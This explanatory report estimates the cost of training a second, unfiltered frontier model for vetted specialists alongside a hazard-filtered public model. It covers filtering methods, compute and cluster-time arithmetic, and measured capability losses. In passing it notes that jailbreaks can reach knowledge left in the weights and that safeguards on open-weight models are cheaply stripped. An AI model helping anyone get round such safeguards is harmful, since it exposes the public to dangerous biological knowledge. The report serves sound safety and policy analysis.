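# The cost of training a second, unfiltered frontier model, and whether it can keep pace with the public one

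## What does it mean to train a filtered and an unfiltered model side by side?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. Its abilities depend heavily on the text its developer trained it on. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are trained on most of what people have put online, and some of that text is dangerous if misused. Virology is the usual example. A paper on how a virus spreads helps a vaccine laboratory and could, in principle, help someone who wants to start an outbreak.

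If a developer leaves text about dangerous viruses out of the training data, both the public and virologists get a model that knows little about these viruses. One remedy is to train a second model on all the data and offer it only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Judging this idea takes some knowledge of how developers build these models.

### From corpus to upgrade

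Training starts with a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine what the model writes. The model learns grammar, French, tax law and virology together, without anyone selecting them, because all of them help it predict the next token.

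A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it usable. The developer shows it examples of good answers (instruction tuning), rewards it for answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct (reinforcement learning), and teaches it to refuse harmful requests (safety training). This stage can involve several models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers trained a separate safety model from their pretrained checkpoint, with its own data and reinforcement learning. They then taught one final model to imitate both the safety model and another model trained for ability.

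How much post-training adds is debatable. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model gains its abilities more or less indiscriminately in pretraining, and that post-training only makes them usable. If they are right, the finished model will lack whatever its pretraining corpus lacks. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI instead credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together.

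Developers rarely release a model just once. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying subscribers. On 17 November, about eleven weeks after the launch, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by its own measurements scored 5.2 points above the earlier model on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A second model meant to match the public one therefore has to keep up with a series of updated models.

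### Hazard filtering

Developers filter hazardous material out of the corpus before training. The simplest filter is a list of words. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of biological risk. In the two-stage version of the filter, a document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the corpus. Any other document goes to a classifier, a small model trained to tell risky biology papers from harmless text, which decides whether to keep it. The researchers ran more than 400 million documents through the pipeline, which added less than 1% to total computation. The pipeline removed around 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing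 dangerous tasks*.

Word lists are good at removing particular facts. *Position* (2026) points out that classifiers can target more abstract content, but warns that the same tools would suit a censor. That warning applies here too, since a filter's owner decides what it removes and outsiders cannot easily see what is gone. EleutherAI complains that companies that report filtering for safety describe neither their methods nor how much text they remove. The Beam developers are more specific than most. Their filters targeted personal data and sexually explicit material, and they plan to add filters for individual harms later.

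Dropping a whole document because of one problem paragraph wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford therefore filter token by token, with a classifier that reads the words on both sides, because "virus" means different things in a medical paper and a computer security report. They tried two ways of handling a flagged token. Under loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Under removal, a marker meaning "hidden" replaces the token, so the model never sees the original. They tested the filtering on medicine as a stand-in for dangerous biology, because their models were too small to show any dangerous skill.

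They acknowledge a weakness that every filter of this kind shares. The classifier detects text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove only the text that makes a model dangerous in it. The two overlap only partly, so much of what the filter removes is ordinary, useful knowledge.

A developer might accept that loss because the alternatives have weaknesses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes three options: putting safety classifiers around the finished model, trying to remove the ability after pretraining, or keeping the ability from developing. Classifiers and refusal training leave the knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusals) may still reach it. Rathi and Radford add that current methods for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject fail after a few steps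 of hostile retraining.

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from several such models. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users and close accounts, so it needs filtering less, though Guerra notes that closed models are not tamper-proof either. EleutherAI argues that a model without the knowledge to make a bomb is little help to a bomber even if it refuses nothing, which applies to both open and closed models.

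### Who would miss the knowledge

The trouble is that defenders need much of the same material. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. The people concerned are easy to find. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, lists several early users of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's restricted model for the life sciences:

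- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses it in designing medical countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build it into a platform that screens mutant enzymes.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations applies it to faster vaccine development, including work against an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine.

Security teams are in a similar position, because a model that has never read about software exploits would be a poor assistant for finding flaws in their own company's code. OpenAI has a product for them too, GPT-6 Cyber. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research.

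OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that institutions working against biological threats "need equally powerful tools". OpenAI sells such tools, so it has an interest in making this claim, but customers complain too. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората*, a Bulgarian report of an article in TIME magazine, gives the example of chatbots that will not discuss which mutations make the COVID virus spread more easily. James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, calls this frustrating but thinks it is the right decision.

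Diggans was talking about refusals, and filtering would leave him worse off. A developer can relax a refusal for a trusted customer by changing settings or training the model a little further, but those steps can't supply knowledge that filtering kept the model from learning.

Vetted access is the process developers use to decide which customers to trust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes. For example, under the conditions in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), an applicant organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, sound governance, and the ability to control who logs in. Companies also go through business verification and compliance screening, while government bodies working on biodefence and public health have a separate route. After approval, OpenAI watches for misuse and can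 withdraw access.

### The duplicate run

The most literal way to serve both groups is to do the whole job twice:

1. The developer assembles one corpus and runs the hazard filter over it. It keeps both versions, the full one and the one with the flagged text taken out.
2. It pretrains a model on the filtered corpus.
3. It pretrains another model on the full corpus, with the same architecture, the same training recipe and the same amount of computation. This is the duplicate run.
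4. It post-trains both. The public model learns to refuse dangerous requests; the specialist model learns to answer difficult professional questions while still refusing plainly malicious ones.
5. It releases the filtered model to everyone and the unfiltered model to vetted users, and then has to decide what to do at the next upgrade.

In the third step, if the filter removes a tenth of the text, the filtered model has to train on other text, or repeat some of what remains, to use the same amount of computation as the unfiltered one. The two models then differ in slightly more than whether they saw the hazardous material.

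EleutherAI and its partners have done the pretraining part of this at small scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. They kept every other setting identical so that any difference in ability had to come from the filter. A company would follow the same procedure, but to have two products rather than to run an experiment.

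Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separately trained models "a gold standard" for access control, which means giving each user only the abilities that user is cleared for. Their reason is that each model "never saw the filtered data". A clever prompt can get a model to reveal knowledge it has learned to withhold, but not knowledge that never entered its weights, and a modest amount of hostile retraining does not add that knowledge. Refusals and output filters offer no such assurance. The praise covers only security. Roland and colleagues think that training and running a separate model for each group of users costs too much at frontier scale, and they use the gold standard mainly as the standard their own cheaper method has to meet.

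Even as a judgement about security, "cannot be coaxed" needs qualification. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with enough data and computing power to recover part of the missing ability. The claim also assumes that the filter caught the relevant text, and when they labelled only half of their training data, filtering removed much less. EleutherAI found that its filtered models answered questions on risky biology almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The claim therefore holds for what a model can recall, against an attacker who has limited data and computing power and no good source to paste in.

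Filtering protects the public model but not the specialist model, whose weights still contain everything the filter removed. The specialist model's safety depends on vetting, monitoring and preventing theft of the weights. Roland and colleagues appeal to the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the permissions their task requires. A single unfiltered model fits that principle badly, since it gives vaccine researchers hacking knowledge and security engineers virology knowledge. Separate models for each profession would fix this but would require more training runs.

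### Level in what?

The specialist line can "keep up" with the public one in two different senses, and keeping up in one sense is only weak evidence that it keeps up in the other.

General parity means that the two models are equally capable at everything outside the filtered subject. If a biosecurity officer asks both to find the error in a budget spreadsheet, their answers should be equally good. If the unfiltered model's answer is worse, she will keep using the public model alongside it. The public model could also be the weaker one, if filtering damages its knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as general biology.

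The domain gap is the difference between the two lines on the filtered subject itself. Suppose the same officer asks why a stock of virus keeps losing strength in the freezer. The unfiltered model gives likely causes and a way to test them, while the filtered one gives a vague answer about storage. Here the developer wants a difference, because without one vetted users have no reason to put up with the paperwork.

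OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, not through a duplicate training run. Its results still show that a model can be ahead in the life sciences overall but behind in the area a hazard filter would target. It scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5, but did worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI notes that it had no specific training in virology. OpenAI also describes the model as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology and for that reason publishes no scores there, so the only evidence for general parity is its own statement.

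Both measures also need a date. A specialist model that matched Astra in September 2026 had GPT-6.2 to match by the middle of November.

### The rival arrangements

In a duplicate run, the developer pretrains two models, one on filtered data and one on full data. There are two cheaper ways to serve the same users. In branching, the developer pretrains once on filtered data and then continues training a copy on the text it had removed. In a shared-weights variant, it pretrains once and sells the same parameters as two products, with different safeguards and customers. Rathi and Radford favour something close to branching. They suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users, and expect a developer to manage this without retraining from scratch.

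OpenAI already sells a shared-weights variant, GPT-Rosalind-6, which it released on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two models differ in how much they will answer and who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right.

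Since the weights are identical, Astra must already have been able to give the extra right answers. Sharing weights makes the variant cheap, but it also means a developer cannot combine it with hazard filtering, because the specialists get their knowledge from the public model, which must therefore have it. Anyone who gets past Astra's refusals is using the same parameters that OpenAI offers only to approved laboratories under another name.

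## How much compute would a second pretraining run add?

The main extra expense of a duplicate run is compute, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest training run it knows of, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

### The bill for one run

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide up their computing, so outsiders estimate the cost of a run from its FLOP count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

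dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

GPUs are the chips that do the training. A GPU's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second, but in practice it sometimes waits for memory, for data from other chips and for repairs. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed it averages over the run. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by 3,600 seconds gives the work one GPU does in an hour. Dividing the run's FLOP by that number gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly price of a GPU gives the cost in dollars.

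For the peak, Denain and Wu use 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip and for the closely related H800. At 35% utilisation one chip gets through about 1.25×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 400 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour that comes to $0.8 billion. Denain and Wu put utilisation in pretraining between 15% and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3 an hour, and the answer moves a long way within those limits:

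| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 400 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | 560 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | 940 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

These ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and a developer is unlikely to get both the worst utilisation and the worst price. If the two vary independently and follow the log-normal distributions that Denain and Wu assume, the median estimate is about $1.3 billion, and there is an 80% chance that the cost falls between about $0.75 billion and $2.25 billion.

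That is probably too high for a leading American developer. Denain and Wu were pricing the models of two Chinese companies, and they chose a low utilisation because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100. Epoch AI's separate estimate for Grok 4 itself is 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. Epoch AI got the same dollar figure in two ways, by multiplying the hours by a rental price of around $2, and by adding the wear on purchased chips to the cost of electricity.

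The two cost estimates are not quite consistent. Doing 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours requires 57% utilisation, well above Denain and Wu's range. Lower-precision arithmetic might explain some of the gap. Chips run faster when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513×10^15 FLOP per second for a model trained that way. With that peak and 35% utilisation, the formula gives about 260 million hours and $0.5 billion. It is only a guess that xAI did this, and Epoch AI warns that its inputs for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's vague public statements. Between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion seems a reasonable estimate for a run of this size on good hardware. Electricity is a small part of that. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $25 million to $60 million at its assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

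### How much of that is pretraining?

Grok 4's total includes reinforcement learning, which a second pretraining run alone would not. The split between reinforcement learning and pretraining is uncertain. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a summary of a technology podcast, reports that xAI used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, for the first time in the industry. That report is second-hand, but it is compatible with xAI's own statement, reported by Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

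"Equal compute" could mean equal FLOP or equal time on the machines. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts to learn from, and chips run at much lower utilisation when generating text than when pretraining, so the same FLOP takes more machine time. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

If xAI split the FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining took 2.5×10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $0.4 billion under the formula at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. If xAI instead split the machine time equally, and reinforcement learning ran at a third of the speed of pretraining, pretraining took three-quarters of the FLOP and would cost about $0.6 billion. Epoch AI's own estimate is 246 million hours, half of which would cost about $250 million. A second pretraining run at Grok 4's scale would therefore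 add roughly a quarter to two-thirds of a billion dollars.

Grok 4 is now an old model, and the flagships of 2026 may have cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run one year after Grok 4 would use 2.5×10^27 FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, the formula gives a cost of $4 billion, of which pretraining would be $2–3 billion if the split stayed the same. This is only a scenario, because public data on closed models have been thin since early 2025 and developers do not always follow the trend, as the GPT-5 example below shows.

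### Setting the run against the research budget

Before the final run, which produces the released model, a developer tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with spending on all research computing at three companies. For OpenAI in 2024, they used an earlier Epoch estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, they took total research computing spending from the listing documents and calculated the cost of the final runs with the formula above.

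| Company | Research compute over a year | Share that went to final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent roughly nine dollars in ten on finding out what to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* draws on an interview in which Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, described experiments as the way to make sure of the method before placing the large bet. A developer that has just pretrained a filtered model has already paid for those experiments. It knows which architecture and learning rate work at full scale, and the unfiltered corpus differs from the filtered one by perhaps a tenth of the text, so the recipe should carry over with little retuning. The developer also has the software that collects, cleans and splits the text, and the filter's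 labels, which now also mark the text on which the two models ought to differ.

Denain and Wu argue that if most spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Rivals have to piece this together from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the finished model, while a developer repeating its own run already has the code.

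A duplicate run therefore doubles the cost of the run and adds something like a tenth to the research budget. A tenth is on the high side for a single model, because Denain and Wu's shares include post-training and cover every model the company released in the period. More recent budgets give a similar proportion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Repeating Grok 4's pretraining would have taken 4–10% of that half-year's research computing. Anthropic's own runs may be larger than Grok 4's, but its budget is also growing fast. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

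The three shares are rough, and some of their weaknesses bear directly on a duplicate run:

- OpenAI's total depends on an accounting guess. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) adds $3 billion of reported training compute to $2 billion for research machines, having assumed that the company writes those machines off over two years. Over four years the total would be about $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%.
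- MiniMax's high share owes a lot to a video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. That version is too low, since the research behind Hailuo stays in the total.
- Z.ai's total leaves out computers that the company owns, so the true share is probably smaller.
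- The shares compare spending and not FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs would make up a larger part of the arithmetic than of the money. For a developer budgeting a second run, the money is the right measure.

Denain and Wu also left out models that a company trained for particular customers without a public release, which would include a specialist model. They think the omission matters little, because companies probably make such models by training a public model's backbone a bit further. If so, none of the three companies was paying for a duplicate run, and the shares describe budgets that did not include one.

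### Months on the cluster

A developer that can afford the chip-hours may still not have the chips free, because pretraining a frontier model takes months. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 246 million H100-hours, which would take 102 days on 100,000 H100s. The pretraining half alone would take 51 days.

Suppose a developer has those 100,000 chips and two models to pretrain. If it trains them one after the other, the public model is ready on day 51 and the specialist model on day 102. If it gives each model half of the chips, both are ready on day 102, which delays the public model by seven weeks without finishing the specialist model any sooner. Uneven splits do no better, because the total work is the same. With 80% of the chips, the public model finishes on day 64, and the specialist model, which gets all the chips after that, still finishes on day 102.

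Based on this arithmetic, a developer should train the public model first and the unfiltered one afterward. It would also know about any faults from the first run before starting the second, and could cancel the second if the public model disappointed.

On real clusters, adding chips to a job does not speed it up in proportion, because the chips spend more time exchanging results and something breaks more often. A run on half of the machines would take somewhat less than twice as long, so the parallel plan might finish a little before day 102. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks collected in *GPT 4.5* that the GPT-4.5 run needed more computing than any one cluster had, so OpenAI had to train across several at once. He put fault tolerance at the top of his list for the next tenfold increase. A developer with two large sites could train one model at each and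 avoid linking them, but the public model would still come out later than if it were trained across both.

Whichever order the developer picks, two runs occupy the cluster for 102 days instead of 51, so the next generation starts seven weeks late unless the developer finds other machines. Compute is growing fivefold a year, or by a factor of about 1.25 in seven weeks, so a next run kept at its planned size would come out about a fifth below the compute trend.

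The biggest companies could do a second run without delaying their next flagship model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That whole fleet would take six days to supply Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours. The fleet is not one cluster, and most of it is busy with experiments or customers, but a company of that size can choose which work to displace.

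A second training run would take chips away from other uses, and Anthropic's accounts allow a crude estimate of what those uses are worth. The company says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving. At that average, moving half a billion dollars of chips from a second training run to serving would bring in over $3 billion. The true figure is surely lower, because revenue also depends on how good the models are, and the customers still waiting may pay less than current ones. Still, the estimate suggests that for a company short of chips, the opportunity cost of a duplicate run could be several times its rental price. Buying more chips at short notice is hard. Anthropic describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months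 ahead, and Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% during 2026.

### What GPT-5 suggests about the real constraint

OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

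The explanation starts with the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024. Until then developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. With the new methods, tripling the small post-training part helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining part. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining does the work of a model that had $200 million of pretraining. (The dollar figures only show the proportions. A footnote to the same article puts GPT-4.5's actual cost closer to Grok 4's $500 million.)

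This explains why OpenAI could do well with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and spare computing for experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, each test takes more computing on a bigger model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A new pretraining run lasting several months was not feasible. At the time, OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

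Epoch AI inferred these motives from outside the company. If the inference is right, one of the richest developers passed up a larger flagship because it lacked the time and the capacity for experiments. A second pretraining run would use up both without improving the flagship, which is a stronger argument against the run than its dollar cost.

The same episode is also encouraging for anyone proposing a specialist line. If developers can pretrain smaller models and make up the difference in post-training, the duplicate run shrinks in proportion. One pretraining run may also serve several releases. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. A developer working that way would pay for one duplicate run every 18 months, but would have to repeat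 the post-training, whose cost is also growing, at every release.

That period may be over. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, and Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Each new base model for the public line requires a second pretraining run for the specialists' model.

### Prohibitive for whom?

Roland and colleagues reject training a separate model for each group of users as "prohibitively costly at frontier scale", citing a 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues. They propose training one model with removable parts instead.

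A price from 2024 says little about affordability now. By Epoch AI's estimate OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 alone, from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. But the size of frontier runs has been growing at about the same rate, so a duplicate run has not necessarily become easier to afford. The useful number is the run's share of the research budget, and there Roland and colleagues and the Epoch estimates turn out to be talking about different numbers of models. The method of Roland and colleagues is meant to serve many groups. In their main comparison they match five separately filtered models, and with four restricted subjects there are sixteen possible combinations of permissions. Multiplying the final-run shares by the number of extra models gives the following additions to each company's research compute:

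| Company | Two models | Five models | Sixteen models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | 10% | 38% | 144% |
| Z.ai | 12% | 49% | 185% |
| MiniMax | 23% | 90% | 339% |

For a company with OpenAI's budget, "prohibitive" is too strong a word for training one public and one specialist model. It is plainly the right word for training a separate model for every combination, which nobody would do. Whether it applies to five models at 38% is a matter of judgement, though a developer short of capacity for experiments would probably refuse.

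The size of the company matters as much as the number of models. Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, more than twice what Z.ai spent on all its research computing in a year and about three and a half times what MiniMax spent. Neither company could afford one run at that scale, let alone a second. They could afford to duplicate a run at their own scale, but it might take a larger share of their spending than it would of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to copy more and experiment less, which would make final runs a larger part of their spending. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and data from three companies can only suggest a pattern.

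For the smallest models, the cost of a second run is not an obstacle. EleutherAI trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2×10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. The formula gives a cost of around $40,000 for that much compute. Even if the true cost was several times higher, a research group can afford to train filtered and unfiltered versions side by side.

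The richest developers can afford a second run. Anthropic held $112 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. But its operating loss for the preceding six months was $693 million, and a duplicate run costing $490 million would have increased that loss by about 70%.

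## How much ability does filtering remove, and does it stay inside the filtered subject?

A second, unfiltered model is worth paying for only if filtering weakens the public model in the filtered subject. Any damage outside that subject also matters, because ordinary users get a less useful model and the specialist model has to make up for more than the missing hazardous knowledge. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in small models.

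### Counting the gap in compute

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8%, so lower is better. Loss falls as a developer spends more on training, so researchers can express a difference in loss as a difference in compute:

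compute slowdown = FLOP spent on the filtered model ÷ FLOP an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

The compute ratio is the inverse of the compute slowdown. Suppose unfiltered models reach a loss of 3.0 on virology papers after 10^18 FLOP and a loss of 2.5 after 10^20. A developer trains a filtered model with 10^20 FLOP, and its loss on virology papers is 3.0. An unfiltered model would have reached that loss with 1% of the compute, so the compute slowdown is 100 and the compute ratio is 0.01. On other text, the slowdown should be close to 1 if the filter works as intended.

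To find the denominator, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted loss against compute on log-log axes, and read off the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss.

### Removing all of medicine

Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages. Medicine stood in for a hazardous subject. They defined it broadly, including diagnosis, drugs, physiology, neurology, immunology and virology, but excluding public health, psychiatry, and genetics and biochemistry with no medical use. They measured loss on medical papers, on biology preprints (to detect damage to a neighboring subject) and on papers from unrelated fields.

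For the largest models, filtering whole documents caused a compute slowdown of about 30× on medical text, and removing individual tokens caused one of more than 7,000×.

Those figures can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford followed a standard recipe that gives a model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. By that rule, their 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters would. The version with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million, which is smaller than the 61 million at which the main series starts. Rathi and Radford also list settings for a 13-million-parameter model and may have used it to anchor the line, but the 7,000 figure still rests on the part of the curve with the least data, so it is safer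 to read it as "thousands".

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a thirtyfold slowdown equals about two years of growth and a 7,000-fold slowdown about five and a half. If the same slowdowns held at frontier scale, a duplicate run would close that gap for the specialists while only doubling the pretraining bill.

Token filtering works much better than document filtering because most documents contain medical words. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but about 77% contained at least one medical token. Nearly six in ten documents therefore stayed in the corpus with some medical content, and models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from stray French phrases in English web pages.

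Loss may exaggerate the gap, because a model that has never had to predict "catheter" will give the word a tiny probability, and a few such words can raise the average loss a lot. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem, so they also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. They did not score noticeably worse in the humanities or in science subjects outside biology and medicine.

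The researchers also asked the models common, open-ended health questions, and another language model graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less likely to be correct. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also named food but listed salmonella and listeria, among other causes. A token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

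A vetted doctor would get nothing useful from the token-filtered model, and would run some risk with the document-filtered one because its answer sounds plausible. The domain gap in these models looks easily large enough to justify a second model, but Rathi and Radford filtered out all of medicine, which no developer would want to withhold from the public.

### Why the gap grows with scale

The slowdown increased with every step up in model size. The loss of both kinds of model falls roughly as a power of compute C, but with different exponents:

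unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)
filtered loss = b × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the unfiltered compute gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − β/α). If β were half of α, the slowdown would grow with the square root of compute, and a run 100 times larger would have a slowdown 10 times larger. (The half is only an example.)

The likely reason is that a larger model learns more from rare material, if that material is in the corpus. As an unfiltered model grows, it improves in medicine because it gets better at everything and because it retains more medicine, whereas a filtered model gains only the general improvement. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that unfiltered protein models also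 improved faster with size than filtered ones.

If the trend continued up to frontier scale, a second, unfiltered training run would add more ability every year. Rathi and Radford are not sure it will continue. They suggest the curve could be U-shaped, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past the filter, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool.

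The filter's effect therefore depends heavily on how many samples slip through. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random to imitate a worse classifier, the slowdown dropped sharply with the first few added errors and then levelled off. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when they began it 40% of the way through training.

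### Removing only the hazardous biology

EleutherAI and its partners filtered for a narrower and more realistic target. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more instructional and specialist material. The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless, which reduced removals there to 4.96%.

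The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but not itself dangerous. It is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. EleutherAI made two versions that are harder to game. One keeps only the 868 questions that other language models could not reliably guess from the answer options alone. In the other, which has 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options side by side, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

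| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

MMLU is a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The other general tests cover common sense and the ability to follow a passage of text.

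With the answer options hidden, the strong filter removed all of the model's score above chance. With the options shown, it removed only 42%, from 18 points above chance to just over 10. EleutherAI suspects that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would survive any filter. If so, the hidden-options result is the better measure of knowledge, and the filter removed nearly all the knowledge it was meant to remove.

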